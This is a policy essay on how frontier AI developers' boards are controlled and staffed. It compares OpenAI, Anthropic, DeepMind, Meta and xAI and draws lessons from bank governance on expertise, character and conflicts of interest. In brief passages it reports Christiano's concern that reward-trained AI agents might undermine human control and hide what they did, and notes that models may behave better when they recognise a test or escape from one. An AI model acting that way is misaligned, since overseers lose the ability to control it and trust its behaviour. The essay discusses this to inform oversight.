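OpenAI's arrangement is simpler. The Foundation holds a special class of shares in OpenAI Group that gives it the sole right to appoint directors, and it can remove any of them. Microsoft, employees and other investors own most of the company but elect none of its directors.

The Foundation's power to appoint directors is separate from its stake of about 26%. Without its special shares, the other owners could outvote it almost three to one in a contested election, even if all the shares in that stake carried votes. With them, the Foundation would still choose every director if OpenAI raised money and new investors reduced its stake to, for example, 15%.

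The stake mainly gives the Foundation money and a reason to care about OpenAI's commercial success. If the Foundation replaced the board and the company lost a fifth of its $852 billion value, the charity would lose $44 billion that it could have spent on its mission. Anthropic's Trust would lose nothing in that situation. The risk of such a loss may discourage the Foundation from using its power without good reason, but it could also make the Foundation reluctant to act when safety requires something expensive.

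The Foundation's directors choose their successors, so a majority of them can ultimately decide who sits on both boards. The two boards have almost the same members, so the directors would largely be deciding whether to remove themselves. Stockholders have no vote at the Foundation, and an attorney general could have a court remove a director only with evidence of a serious breach of duty.

Corporate law scholar Jesse Fried has criticised directors whom investors cannot easily remove, citing the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, it agreed to leave the brand's social mission to an independent board that chose its own members. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in Israeli-occupied territory. Fortune (2026) reports that seven American states withdrew almost $1 billion of pension investments from Unilever, and that Unilever's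 market value fell by $20 billion to $26 billion over the following months. Fried called the structure "an ill-considered arrangement" and said he had assumed nobody would copy it. According to Fortune, OpenAI had the same problem before its 2025 restructuring.

The fall in Unilever's value is weak evidence of what the ice cream dispute cost, because other factors, including rising costs, could also have lowered its share price. Fried's point about accountability is stronger. If the Foundation's directors use their power badly, investors may have no way to correct them before the company suffers. But a board that investors could easily replace would struggle to put safety ahead of their profits, and enabling the board to do that is the main reason to have the Foundation in control.

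### Founder control at Meta, Alphabet and SpaceX

Mark Zuckerberg owns about an eighth of Meta but has roughly 60% of the votes, because most of his shares carry ten votes each and the public's shares carry one. He can therefore elect or remove the whole board on his own. He would not need to wait for a meeting, because Meta's certificate of incorporation lets stockholders act by written consent while the ten-vote shares hold a majority of the votes.

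Other stockholders can propose policies at Meta's annual meetings, but their proposals fail if Zuckerberg votes against them. The Straits Times reports that Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to settle concerns about children's safety. The company had spent years resisting investors who tried to raise those concerns at its meetings. A board that had to answer to those investors might have acted sooner, although stockholders at other companies have supported profitable products that hurt people.

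Zuckerberg's power depends more on ownership than the Anthropic founders' power does. If one founder holds all the ten-vote shares, he needs at least one-eleventh of the company's stock, or about 9%, to keep half the votes. Meta's planned non-voting shares would lower that figure to about 4.5%, because every stockholder would receive one for each share already held, and Zuckerberg could sell all his new shares without losing a vote. That is still far more than the 0.25% that Anthropic's founders could fall to.

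Larry Page and Sergey Brin together have slightly more than half of Alphabet's votes. Each needs the support of the other, or of many other stockholders, to change the board. Alphabet does not let stockholders act by written consent, so the two men would have to vote at a stockholders' meeting. The directors would have some time to respond before the meeting but could not block the result.

Alphabet owns Google DeepMind outright, so the laboratory's leaders answer to Alphabet's management, which answers to Alphabet's board. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that DeepMind had spent years seeking a more independent legal structure and that Google had ended the talks. DeepMind therefore has nothing comparable to Anthropic's Trust. If its researchers thought a model was too dangerous to release, they would have to persuade Alphabet's leaders, who are also responsible for its search and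 advertising businesses.

At SpaceX, Musk's extra votes let him choose the directors who oversee both xAI and the rocket business. He is also the chief executive, so the board is responsible for supervising someone who can remove its members. Zuckerberg is likewise both controlling shareholder and chief executive at Meta, while Page and Brin gave up their executive jobs at Alphabet in 2019.

### Who could change the board tomorrow

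People with the legal power to replace a board may have good reasons not to use it. The table shows who could replace a majority of the directors at each developer and what would probably discourage them from doing so.

| Developer | Who could replace a majority | What would deter them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | The trustees, by replacing the four directors they elect | A stockholder override, a suit to enforce the trust agreement, departures by founders and staff |
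| OpenAI | A majority of the Foundation's directors | A loss on the Foundation's stake, a revolt by staff and investors, action by an attorney general |
| Google DeepMind | Page and Brin together, at an Alphabet stockholders' meeting | Disagreement between them, a fall in the value of their shares |
| Meta | Zuckerberg alone | A fall in the value of his shares, difficulty finding respected replacements |
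| xAI | Musk alone, through SpaceX | A fall in the value of his shares, objections from government customers |

Founders who control a listed company rarely need to remove directors, because they can avoid nominating people likely to oppose them. The law still requires those directors to use their own judgment, but a director who votes to delay a model against the founder's wishes can lose her seat, even if her decision was careful and lawful.

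Anthropic's trustees can protect a director who supports a delay, since neither investors nor founders can remove her without cause. But the trustees must be willing to do so while the company loses money and its staff object, and they must know enough about AI to judge whether her reasons are sound.

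## Expertise as a condition of membership

Anthropic's trustees cannot tell whether a director was right to delay a model unless they, or someone they trust, understand the evidence she relied on. The other directors voting on the delay have the same problem. Delaware law lets a company set qualifications for directors in its certificate of incorporation or bylaws, so a developer could require its board to include the expertise to understand such evidence, rather than leave that choice to whoever picks the directors.

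### What a board has to be able to judge

Safety evidence usually reaches directors as a summary from the officers. Suppose directors read that testers tried 300 times to get a model to help with a biological weapon and failed every time. A model that helps once in 500 attempts would pass this test more often than not. An attacker who tried the same model 2,000 times would have about a 98% chance of success, assuming the attempts are independent. The result is even weaker evidence of safety if the model recognised the test and behaved better because of it, which Anthropic has told investors could happen.

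Every director should be able to follow that reasoning and ask how many attempts the testers made, how skilled they were and what they counted as a failure, but she does not need to be able to design the test. The board also needs a few members who can read the full technical report and notice if nobody tested for a dangerous ability.

Different directors can supply the other kinds of knowledge. Someone should understand security well enough to judge whether a spy could steal a model or an AI agent could escape from a test. Judging the risk of catastrophic misuse takes some knowledge of biology and hacking. A finance expert can tell the others whether the company could survive a six-month delay with its chip contracts still running, and a lawyer can tell them what they must report. Someone who has worked in government may foresee how officials would react to an accident.

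Listed companies already divide expertise this way on their audit committees. Nasdaq requires every member of the committee to be able to read financial statements, and at least one to have experience in finance or accounting. US securities rules also require the company to disclose whether the committee has a financial expert and, if not, to explain why. A developer could adopt the same rule for its safety committee.

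### Who has the expertise now

The OpenAI Foundation's board had eight members in late 2025, after the economist Larry Summers resigned. It has added three in 2026, which makes eleven if nobody has left since. Two of the three joined in July and come from finance. David Vélez founded and runs Nubank, a digital bank with more than 135 million customers, and Robin Vince runs the financial services company BNY. The Foundation also appointed both to the board of OpenAI Group. Vince was once chief risk officer at Goldman Sachs, so he has experience limiting the risks that traders take.

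OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has gained independent technical knowledge since its creation. When OpenAI (2024) announced it that May, three directors from business and law led it with Sam Altman, and its technical experts were company employees. Zico Kolter, who now chairs the committee, joined later in 2024. He directs the Machine Learning Department at Carnegie Mellon University, and OpenAI described his research as mostly about AI safety and the robustness of models, meaning how well they withstand attempts to trick them.

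Anthropic's safety and risk committee has nobody with that background. Vas Narasimhan is a physician who ran drug development at Novartis before he became its chief executive, and Chris Liddell was chief financial officer of Microsoft and General Motors before he worked in the White House. Narasimhan's experience is still relevant, because a drug company also has to decide whether test results justify releasing a product that could kill people. But at Novartis an outside regulator checked the data and could refuse approval, while AI models in the United States need no such approval.

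Anthropic's board once had an outside director from the field. Luke Muehlhauser, who had earlier run the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, stepped down in May 2024 to focus on his work at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Anthropic announced his departure together with the arrival of Jay Kreps, a software entrepreneur.

The Trust had four members and one vacancy in October 2026, according to *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026). Its chair, Neil Buddy Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. Richard Fontaine runs a national security research institute, and Anthropic cited his past work at the National Security Council and the State Department. Ben Bernanke led the Federal Reserve through the 2008 financial crisis. When he joined in July, Anthropic (2026) noted that he had won a Nobel Prize for research on banks'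 role in such crises. Christopher Stubbs helped discover that the expansion of the universe is accelerating and belongs to JASON, a group of scientists that advises the American government on defence and technology.

The vacancy arose when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, left the Trust in August to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. He had been a trustee for about seven months and was the Trust's only senior lawyer.

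The table sorts the members of the three bodies by their main experience, and some people appear twice. It omits Altman, Bret Taylor and Adam D'Angelo at OpenAI and Reed Hastings at Anthropic, who are all mainly technology executives.

| Field | OpenAI Foundation's board | Anthropic's board, October 2026 | The Trust, October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI safety | Kolter, Christiano | Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei | None |
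| Security and defence | Nakasone | None | Fontaine, Stubbs |
| Medicine and global health | Desmond-Hellmann | Narasimhan | Shah |
| Finance and economics | Ogunlesi, Vélez, Vince | Liddell, Razavi | Bernanke |
| Law | Seligman | None | None |
| Government and public policy | Nakasone, Christiano | Liddell | Bernanke, Fontaine |

Four of these 21 people have worked on AI safety, and two of them are executives whom Anthropic's board is supposed to supervise. Dario Amodei did safety research before he co-founded the company, and Daniela Amodei managed safety and policy teams at OpenAI. The other two, Kolter and Paul Christiano, are outsiders who sit on the same OpenAI committee. Both are non-voting observers on the board of OpenAI Group.

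Anthropic told investors that it intends the trustees to have expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. None of the current trustees has expertise in AI safety. Zvi Mowshowitz complained that the Trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". This would matter less if the trustees, who choose directors and don't have to evaluate models themselves, had chosen directors who can. But none of the three directors whom the Trust had on the board in October has worked on AI safety. Without a specialist among them, the trustees may also find it hard to tell a good safety researcher from a persuasive one.

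### Paul Christiano's appointment at OpenAI

Christiano is the clearest case of a developer choosing a director for his knowledge of AI safety. From 2017 to 2021, he led research at OpenAI on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend. He helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model to give answers people prefer. He then founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, was one of the Trust's first trustees, and went to work for the American government on testing frontier models.

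In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed him to its board and to the Safety and Security Committee. He is also a non-voting observer on OpenAI Group's board, so he can vote when the committee considers whether to halt a release, but not when OpenAI Group's directors set a budget or a training schedule that leaves little time for tests.

In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that he accepted because he believes there is a meaningful risk that people will catastrophically and irreversibly lose control of AI in the very near term. He put this risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, and said that the figures express his personal belief and do not come from a precise model. They imply an average risk of about 6% a year in the second and third years if the first passes safely.

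Christiano's argument begins with the automation of AI research. OpenAI has predicted that it might be able to automate this research fully within 18 months, while Christiano thinks it could take anywhere from several months to several years. Automated researchers could then build better ones. He thinks the six months after full automation could bring more progress in algorithms than the nearly ten years since the Transformer, the design behind today's language models.

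The other half of the argument is that AI agents, which developers train by rewarding success at tasks, might learn to pursue reward by undermining human control and hiding what they have done. Christiano wrote that recent incidents suggest this risk is more than theoretical. If developers build AI far more capable than people without solving the problem, he expects them to lose control of it permanently, and most people could die.

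He does not think the industry, including OpenAI, is on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, and he believes doing so would take national and international coordination. He joined because he thinks a single developer can still do a lot by improving its safeguards, slowing down where necessary and sharing its evidence. He also wrote that his joining neither endorses nor criticises OpenAI's safety practices, and that people should judge the company by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify. That standard suits his own appointment too, because an expert's presence on a committee can reassure the public whether or not anyone takes his advice.

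Christiano is keeping his government job as a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests frontier models. To avoid a conflict of interest, he will take no part there in anything that concerns OpenAI or in evaluating any company's models. The wider recusal makes sense, because a director of OpenAI should not be evaluating its competitors' models, but it also means the government loses one of its most experienced evaluators for this work.

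### What happened at banks whose directors were experts

Nobody can yet measure whether safety experts make AI boards more careful, because there are only a handful of developers and hardly any of their directors are safety experts. Banks offer a much larger sample. After the 2008 financial crisis, many people blamed bank directors for not understanding the risks they had approved. If they were right, boards with more financial experts should have done better.

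*Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance* (Minton, Taillard and Williamson, 2014) examined whether the share of independent directors with a background in finance was related to risk and performance at American bank holding companies, the parent companies of banks. Banks with a larger share of these directors took more risk before the 2007–2008 financial crisis, judged by their balance sheets and share prices. They performed slightly better than other banks before the crisis and much worse during it.

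The experts seem to have supported risks that looked good for stockholders at the time. The study found that the result was not explained by powerful chief executives filling their boards with friendly bankers. An invented example shows why understanding a risk might make a director more willing to take it. A bank has $100 billion of assets, funded by $95 billion of borrowing and $5 billion of stockholders' money. It can make a bet with a 90% chance of gaining $2 billion and a 10% chance of losing $30 billion. On average the bet loses $1.2 billion. But stockholders cannot lose more than their $5 billion, so on average they gain $1.3 billion, while the lenders, or a government that rescues them, lose $2.5 billion. A director who serves the stockholders and can do this calculation may vote for the bet, while a less expert colleague might reject it because it looks frightening.

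In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2013) scored the strength of risk management at just over 70 of the largest listed bank holding companies for the years 1995 to 2010. The score depended on whether the bank had a chief risk officer, whether that person was a senior executive and among the five best paid, and how their pay compared with the chief executive's. It also depended on whether the board's risk committee included an independent director with banking experience and how often the committee met.

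Banks with higher scores before the crisis had fewer bad loans and better returns during it. They also had lower tail risk, which the study measured as the average fall in a bank's shares on the worst 5% of trading days in a year, or about 13 days.

The two findings are fairly easy to reconcile, because a bank's risk management score also rises if it has an expert on its risk committee, who can work with a senior risk officer. Expertise spread across the whole board is not tied to responsibility for risk. Neither study proves cause and effect. Cautious banks may appoint strong risk officers and would have taken fewer risks anyway, and adventurous banks may look for directors who understand complicated bets.

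I would not expect a safety researcher to behave like a banker on a bank's board.

At an AI company, the closer equivalent of the bankers is an investor or an engineer who has spent a career making models more capable and can see what the company would lose from a delay. Adding such people to a board could make it more willing to take risks. The finding about risk officers probably applies better to AI developers. If a developer's head of safety ranks below its head of sales and can reach the directors only through the chief executive, one expert on the board will struggle to make up for that.

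The methods apply less well to AI companies than the lessons do. Banks have decades of data on bad loans, and their losses show up in their share prices. There is no comparable data on catastrophes caused by AI, and most of the harm would fall on people who own no shares. Directors' goals may also differ. OpenAI requires its directors to consider only the mission on safety issues, which is supposed to stop them from making the calculation in the bank example.

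### Criteria and what they cost

American regulators drew a similar lesson and now require the largest banks to have a board risk committee with at least one member experienced in managing risk at a large, complex firm. Regulators in several countries also examine bank directors' character. A rule on board expertise at AI developers could have four parts.

The easiest option is a skills matrix, a grid of directors and their fields of knowledge, which many listed companies already publish. Anthropic's would have shown that none of its independent directors had expertise in AI safety in October 2026. Companies may fill in the grid too generously, however. A heading such as "technology" would cover both Kolter and someone who once ran a streaming service, so the company should state what a director must have done to be credited with each skill, such as designing or reviewing safety tests of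 advanced models.

A minimum number of technical members is harder to evade. Two is a sensible minimum, because colleagues can't easily tell when a lone expert is wrong, and she may be ill or have a conflict of interest on the day of a vote. Technical members should have votes on the board that sets budgets and training schedules, which Kolter and Christiano do not have. At Anthropic, two such directors would fill half of the Trust's four seats and leave less room for finance, law and security. A narrow requirement also makes vacancies last longer. Even without such a requirement, the Trust left Kreps's seat empty for months, as loops pointed out.

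Directors also need time to use their expertise. Surveys typically find that directors of listed American companies spend around 250 hours a year on each board. If a developer releases eight models a year and the evidence on each takes 20 hours to study, that work alone takes 160 hours, not counting emergencies. Narasimhan, Vélez and Vince all run very large companies full time. A developer could require members of its safety committee to commit a day or two a week, but this would exclude most serving chief executives. The developer would also have to pay directors more, and a director who depends on the fee may be less willing to risk losing it.

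Independent staff would help with both time and knowledge. A safety committee could employ its own researchers, who would see raw test results and report to the committee instead of to the chief executive. Ten of them at $2 million each would cost $20 million a year. Anthropic takes in that much in less than three hours, based on the third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion that thezvi reports. The more serious drawbacks are slower decisions, more people who could leak secrets, and resentment from safety teams whose work the staff would check. If a company had the money or goodwill for only one of the four measures, the evidence from banks suggests choosing this one, because part-time directors with full-time help can question officers much more effectively than part-time experts working alone.

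### Experts with ties to the industry

One objection is that the people who know most about frontier models gained that knowledge at the companies that build them. Christiano used to work for OpenAI. Kolter co-founded Gray Swan AI, which sells security tests to AI developers. A rule that excluded everyone with such a history would leave a board with very few candidates who had seen a frontier model before its release.

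A company can get most of the benefit of directors' technical knowledge without accepting all their ties to the industry. A director who sells her shares no longer has that reason to favour a release, but she keeps the experience from a job she left five years ago. The company could require technical directors to give up any stock in AI developers and to stay out of decisions that affect their other employers, as Christiano is doing in his government job. It could also bar them from working for a developer for a year or two after they leave the board. Each condition would put off some good candidates, particularly younger researchers whose wealth is largely in stock.

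Giving up stock would not make experts' views more diverse, however. Christiano and Dario Amodei co-wrote a 2017 paper that laid the groundwork for reinforcement learning from human feedback, and they now help govern competing companies. People who trained in the same few laboratories may share assumptions that none of them thinks to question. A scientist from another field, such as Stubbs, knows less about AI but has no stake in its methods, and may be quicker to ask whether a test measures what the developer claims. He would be most useful on a board with someone like Christiano, who could tell him whether the developer's answer made sense.

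## Moral standing and independence as conditions of membership

A director who understands a safety report can still mislead her colleagues about it, or keep quiet about her objections for fear of losing her seat. Companies therefore look for character as well as knowledge. Anthropic wrote that it had wanted people of "strong character" as the Trust's first members, but it did not explain how it had judged their character. A company that made moral standing a formal condition of membership would have to define it clearly enough to exclude somebody.

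### Four meanings of moral standing

Moral standing is easiest to assess when it means the absence of disqualifying conduct, such as a fraud conviction or a regulator's ban, because a company can look these up. But a clean record may only mean that someone settled privately, resigned before an investigation finished, or never held a job in which she could do much harm. Accusations, in turn, can make someone look worse than he is. In May 2026 Sam Altman faced claims of self-dealing from state attorneys general and from Elon Musk, who owns a competitor, according to Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies that dealt* (2026). If a company excluded everyone who had been accused, a rival could remove a director by suing him.

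Honesty is harder to establish, because someone has to compare what a person said with what he knew at the time. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, has accused Sam Altman of not telling the board that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund while claiming to be an independent director with no financial interest in the company, according to Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member*. OpenAI has said that it put the fund in his name temporarily and that he had no financial interest in it. At the trial of Musk's lawsuit, Altman testified that he believed he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson", as Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reported. The jury decided only that Musk had sued too late, so it did not rule on whether Altman had been honest.

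Britain's financial regulator fined and banned Jes Staley, a former chief executive of Barclays, for approving a letter in which the bank misled the regulator about how close he had been to the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, not for the friendship itself. A tribunal upheld the ban in 2025. The regulator could compare the letter with Staley's own emails, which a nominating committee can't do if it relies on references and an interview.

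Someone can also show moral standing by giving something up for a principle. David Robinson resigned from OpenAI in 2026 after three and a half years and publicly warned that its safety culture was broken, as he explained in an interview published by WBOI as *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026). It is unclear what he gave up by leaving. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, refused to promise not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose shares worth about $1.7 million, most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later dropped the demand.

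A sacrifice is good evidence of resolve but weak evidence of judgment, since people also give up jobs for mistaken causes. Its size matters only relative to what the person still has, so giving up $1 million is a serious test for most researchers but a trivial one for a billionaire. Relying on this evidence also favours people who quit, while a board needs some members who will stay and keep arguing.

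The remaining meaning is the trust of the wider public. A company could measure it with surveys or public hearings, but people often trust a name because they recognise it. Different parts of the public also read the same career in opposite ways. In an interview with Shapira, *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*, the campaigner Holly Elmore calls Joe Carlsmith a sellout for joining Anthropic and argues that nobody serious about safety can work there. Many people inside the company presumably think the opposite. When Paul Christiano joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, *OpenAI Report Card* suggested that the timing looked more like public relations than good governance, though his expertise was not in doubt.

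### Larry Summers's resignation

Summers, a former US Treasury secretary and president of Harvard, joined OpenAI's board in November 2023. Metz (2025) reported in *Larry Summers steps down from OpenAI board over Epstein ties* that the company wanted his connections on Wall Street and in Washington. Summers also helped review the board's dismissal of Altman. Two years later a congressional committee released his emails with Epstein. On 17 November 2025 Summers said he was "deeply ashamed" of continuing to communicate with Epstein, and withdrew from public commitments. He left OpenAI's board two days later.

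Summers lost the public's trust, although no court had found that he broke the law and OpenAI did not accuse him of lying to it. OpenAI said that it respected his decision and appreciated his contributions, but did not explain whether it would have removed him or what conduct it considers disqualifying. The Wall Street Journal had reported in 2023, before his appointment, that Summers met Epstein several times after Epstein's 2008 conviction. OpenAI could have known about the relationship when it chose him, but not what the emails contained. A published standard would have required OpenAI to decide then whether the relationship mattered.

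### How European supervisors assess bank directors

Europe's banks have such a standard. In the countries that use the euro, the European Central Bank (ECB) supervises the largest banks and decides whether their directors are "fit and proper". An assessment usually goes as follows:

1. The bank chooses a candidate and assesses her itself. Banks have the primary responsibility for these checks, and the ECB acts as a "gatekeeper", according to JD Supra's *European Central Bank Finalizes Guide on Fitness and Propriety Assessments*, a summary of an earlier version of the rules.
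2. The bank sends supervisors a questionnaire, the candidate's CV and its own assessment. PwC Legal reports that regulators have drafted minimum contents for all three documents.
3. National supervisors and the ECB check the information, ask for more if they need it, and may interview the candidate.
4. The ECB approves her, approves her on conditions, or refuses. It might require her to leave another board or take training.
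5. After the appointment, the bank must immediately report new facts that could change the result, such as a criminal investigation or a new conflict of interest, under the ECB's *Fit and proper* (2026).

In many countries a candidate cannot start work until supervisors have made their decision, while in others they check her after she starts. The ECB's *Guide to fit and proper assessments* (2021) covers experience, reputation, conflicts of interest and independence of mind. Supervisors also ask whether the candidate has enough time for the role and whether the board as a whole has the right mix of skills.

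Supervisors treat a candidate's reputation as good unless evidence gives them reasonable doubt. They can consider an unfinished prosecution, weighing how serious the accusation is and how far the case has gone. They also consider how open the candidate has been with them, so hiding an old penalty may hurt her chances more than disclosing it.

Independence of mind means that a director can form her own view, question colleagues and resist groupthink. Bank supervisors distinguish it from freedom from conflicts of interest, because a person with no financial ties to a bank may still be too timid to oppose its chief executive. They can ask a candidate about past disagreements, but an interview is weak evidence of how she would behave when a powerful colleague wanted her vote.

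Before refusing a candidate, the ECB explains its concerns and lets her and the bank respond. If it then refuses her, it must give reasons, and the candidate and the bank can ask an internal review board to examine the decision or challenge it in the European Union's courts. Formal refusals are rare, partly because banks tend to withdraw candidates when supervisors express doubts. This spares the candidate public embarrassment, but outsiders learn little about what standard the ECB applies.

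The standard also varies between countries. Allen & Overy's *ECB publishes new guide to fit and proper assessment of bank managers* points out that the ECB's guide is not legally binding and doesn't replace national law. The European Banking Authority (EBA, 2026) consulted between February and May 2026 on revised guidelines intended to make assessments more consistent.

### What an AI version would require

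A bank needs a licence to operate, so its supervisor can insist on suitable directors. AI developers in the United States need no licence, so a government veto over their directors would require new legislation. A company could create a weaker version of this veto itself by requiring in its bylaws that an outside panel approve every new director. The panel would have to be hard for management to dismiss, or the company could replace it as soon as it rejected a candidate.

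For an AI developer, the list of relevant conduct would also have to include hiding a failed safety test, misleading a government evaluator and punishing an employee who reported a danger, alongside fraud and insolvency. Much of the evidence would come from former colleagues, so developers would have to let them speak to the assessors despite any confidentiality agreement. The assessors would also need internal documents to check the colleagues' claims.

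A government could abuse the power to reject directors. Anthropic temporarily withdrew its Mythos and Fable models in June 2026 during a dispute with the Trump administration over cybersecurity, and it has fought the Pentagon in court over military use of its models, according to NDTV Profit's *Former Fed Chairman Ben Bernanke Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust*. An official who could reject Anthropic's directors would have had another way to pressure the company in either dispute. Published criteria, written reasons, a deadline and an appeal to a judge would reduce this danger, but they would also make it slower to exclude someone unsuitable.

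Assessing directors alone would miss the people who choose them. European supervisors also examine the reputation of anyone who wants to acquire at least 10% of a bank. An equivalent rule for AI would have to cover Anthropic's trustees and the founders who control Meta, Alphabet and SpaceX. Refusing to approve a founder who already controls a company would be much harder than refusing a new director, because the regulator would have to take away his votes or make him sell his shares.

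### Financial independence

Financial interests deserve to be treated separately from character, because a company can check what someone owns more easily than what kind of person she is, and because a conflict of interest can affect an honest director without her noticing.

*OpenAI Report Card* found that nine of the OpenAI Foundation's 11 directors also sat on OpenAI Group's board in October 2026, which is consistent with the appointments OpenAI has announced. The other two, Zico Kolter and Christiano, sit only on the Foundation's board. The restructuring agreement with California's attorney general required the Foundation to add one such director within a year, and it appointed Christiano about six weeks before the deadline.

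The overlap gives the Foundation detailed knowledge of the business, which a separate board would have to get from OpenAI Group's officers. But the nine directors who serve on both boards can outvote the other two. Ellen Aprill, the nonprofit law expert, told Stokel-Walker that with so many directors on both boards, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

A rule against owning OpenAI shares would miss some of the largest conflicts of interest. Altman holds no direct equity in OpenAI, but a document shown at the 2026 trial listed his investments in nine companies that had done business with OpenAI. Reuters put their total value at more than $2 billion at the end of 2025. The largest was a $1.7 billion stake in Helion Energy, which is trying to build a fusion power plant and agreed in 2024 to supply OpenAI with energy. Private investors valued Helion at $5.4 billion, so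 his stake was nearly a third of the company. If a larger deal with OpenAI raised Helion's value by a tenth, he would gain about $170 million.

Altman testified that he had recused himself from the 2024 agreement "on both sides" and had not signed it. He also testified that he had asked OpenAI's board in late 2022 to explore working with Helion, and had vouched for it as a good deal. Recusal doesn't undo an earlier recommendation, especially one from a chief executive whose opinion everyone involved already knows. OpenAI's 2024 content deal with Reddit raised a similar problem. Altman, then a large Reddit shareholder, took part in the negotiations, but he said other people were in the room and the board was to approve the final terms.

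Other OpenAI leaders had interests too. *OpenAI Report Card* lists Adam D'Angelo, a director, as a shareholder in the chip maker Cerebras, whose contract with OpenAI is worth $20 billion according to the report card and $10 billion according to Reuters. Altman's stake in Cerebras was only $3.2 million. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, disclosed in court that he owned Cerebras shares at times when OpenAI was discussing buying the company, according to Khaleej Times' *OpenAI co-founder discloses nearly $30 billion stake, financial ties to Altman*. Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, also runs Sierra, an AI company that *OpenAI Report Card* describes as an OpenAI partner. None of this proves that OpenAI overpaid anyone. But successful technology investors often own part of a company's suppliers, so a board that recruits them needs a stricter rule than recusal from the final vote, such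 as requiring directors to sell the stake or stay out of the deal from the beginning.

Anthropic has a stricter rule for its trustees. When Ben Bernanke joined them, Anthropic explained that trustees have no stake in the company and receive pay only for their time and service.

However, the rule covers the trustees but not the directors they elect. It also doesn't stop a trustee from hoping for a job at the company, such as the one Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar left the Trust to take. Nothing public suggests that the prospect influenced his work, but a waiting period before trustees could join the company would remove any doubt. Charitable gifts are a subtler problem, because Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away most of their stock and a trustee who runs a charity could hope to receive some of it. The Trust could require trustees to disclose such gifts and to refuse them while in office.

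### Whose morality, and from which circles

Directors who have clean records and are financially independent can still disagree on moral questions. One honest director may think it right to accept a small risk of catastrophe in exchange for cures for major diseases, while another may think nobody has the right to impose that risk on people who never agreed to it. Both would pass a character test, but they would vote differently on the same model. Whoever selects the directors therefore also selects which moral views prevail.

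Kevin Frazier, who directs the AI Innovation and Law Program at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that choosing five people to oversee such important decisions is "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals." He noted that Anthropic's founders had helped choose the first trustees, which he thought could help preserve the company's mission or raise doubts about the trustees' independence. The trustees now select new ones in consultation with the company, so people who already accept its basic approach still strongly influence who joins. A person who thinks nobody should build frontier AI is unlikely to be chosen, however good her character.

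The trustees also come from a small part of society. All four who were in office in October 2026 had reached the top of their professions. Dario Amodei has predicted that AI could replace as much as half of white-collar work in the coming years, yet none of the four has the kind of job he meant. Eminence has advantages, because people with secure reputations can risk losing a seat and can reach officials easily. But their reputations rest largely on the opinion of other eminent people, who may share their blind spots.

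Asked whether Altman could be trusted, Toner replied that we are in a bad position if our hopes for the future depend on a single person being trustworthy, according to Infobae's *Exdirectora de OpenAI advirtió que las empresas de IA usan esta tecnología* (2026). She wants different structures and more people with more perspectives involved. In another interview, SRF's *Ex-Verwaltungsrätin von OpenAI Helen Toner über Folgen von KI*, she called for companies to disclose how they make decisions and to admit independent auditors. Similarly, Robinson thinks AI companies need the redundancy that airlines have, where a tired mechanic can tick the wrong box without causing a crash because there are other safeguards.

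Simple arithmetic supports Toner's view if directors act independently of one another. Suppose each director has a 10% chance of giving way under pressure on a decision that matters. A company that depends on one director then fails one time in ten. If four of seven must give way, the chance falls to about 0.3%. But directors with similar careers and friends are likely to give way together, and dishonesty can spread. Tasha McCauley, another former OpenAI director, testified that the board had heard of a "toxic culture" in which others were copying dishonest behaviour, as Piedmont Exedra reported. Adding a fifth eminent trustee therefore protects the public less than adding someone from a different background.

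### Seats for workers, the public or citizens chosen by lot

German law is the best-known example of putting workers on boards. In companies with more than 2,000 employees, workers' representatives fill half the seats on the supervisory board, which appoints the managers. The shareholders' side can choose the chair, who breaks ties. Jäger, Schoefer and Heining tested a milder version in *Labor in the Boardroom* (2021). They compared German companies that had to give workers a third of the seats with slightly younger ones that a 1994 reform had exempted. Worker seats did not raise wages and, if anything, increased investment, which is evidence against the fear that workers would take too much money out of a company, though the study did not examine safety.

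An employee director at an AI developer could pass on warnings that the chief executive preferred to keep from the board. Colleagues would probably tell her about a failed test sooner than they would tell an outside director. But employees at these companies often own valuable stock, so many would lose money from a delay, and they have chosen to work on the technology. They also cannot speak for office workers elsewhere whose jobs AI might replace.

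A government can appoint directors to represent the public. When Congress created the satellite company Comsat in 1962, it let the president choose three of the 15 directors, with the Senate's approval, while shareholders elected the rest. Three directors can ask questions but can't win a vote on their own, and a president may prefer loyal appointees to independent ones. Under Delaware law, such a director at an AI developer would also owe the same duties as her colleagues, so she could not simply vote for whatever the public wanted.

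Choosing citizens by lot, as courts choose jurors, avoids selecting directors for their eminence or through political patronage. But two directors chosen this way would represent the public badly. If a fifth of the population holds a certain view, there is a 64% chance that neither director shares it, while a panel of 100 would include about 20 people who do. Most people chosen by lot would also need months of training before they could follow a safety report.

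Random selection suits a separate panel better than a board. In 2016 Ireland brought together 99 randomly chosen citizens to discuss abortion, among other subjects. After hearing from experts and campaigners, they recommended liberalising the law. Two-thirds of voters agreed in a 2018 referendum. Anthropic tried a lighter version in 2023, when it asked about 1,000 Americans to help write the principles for an experimental model.

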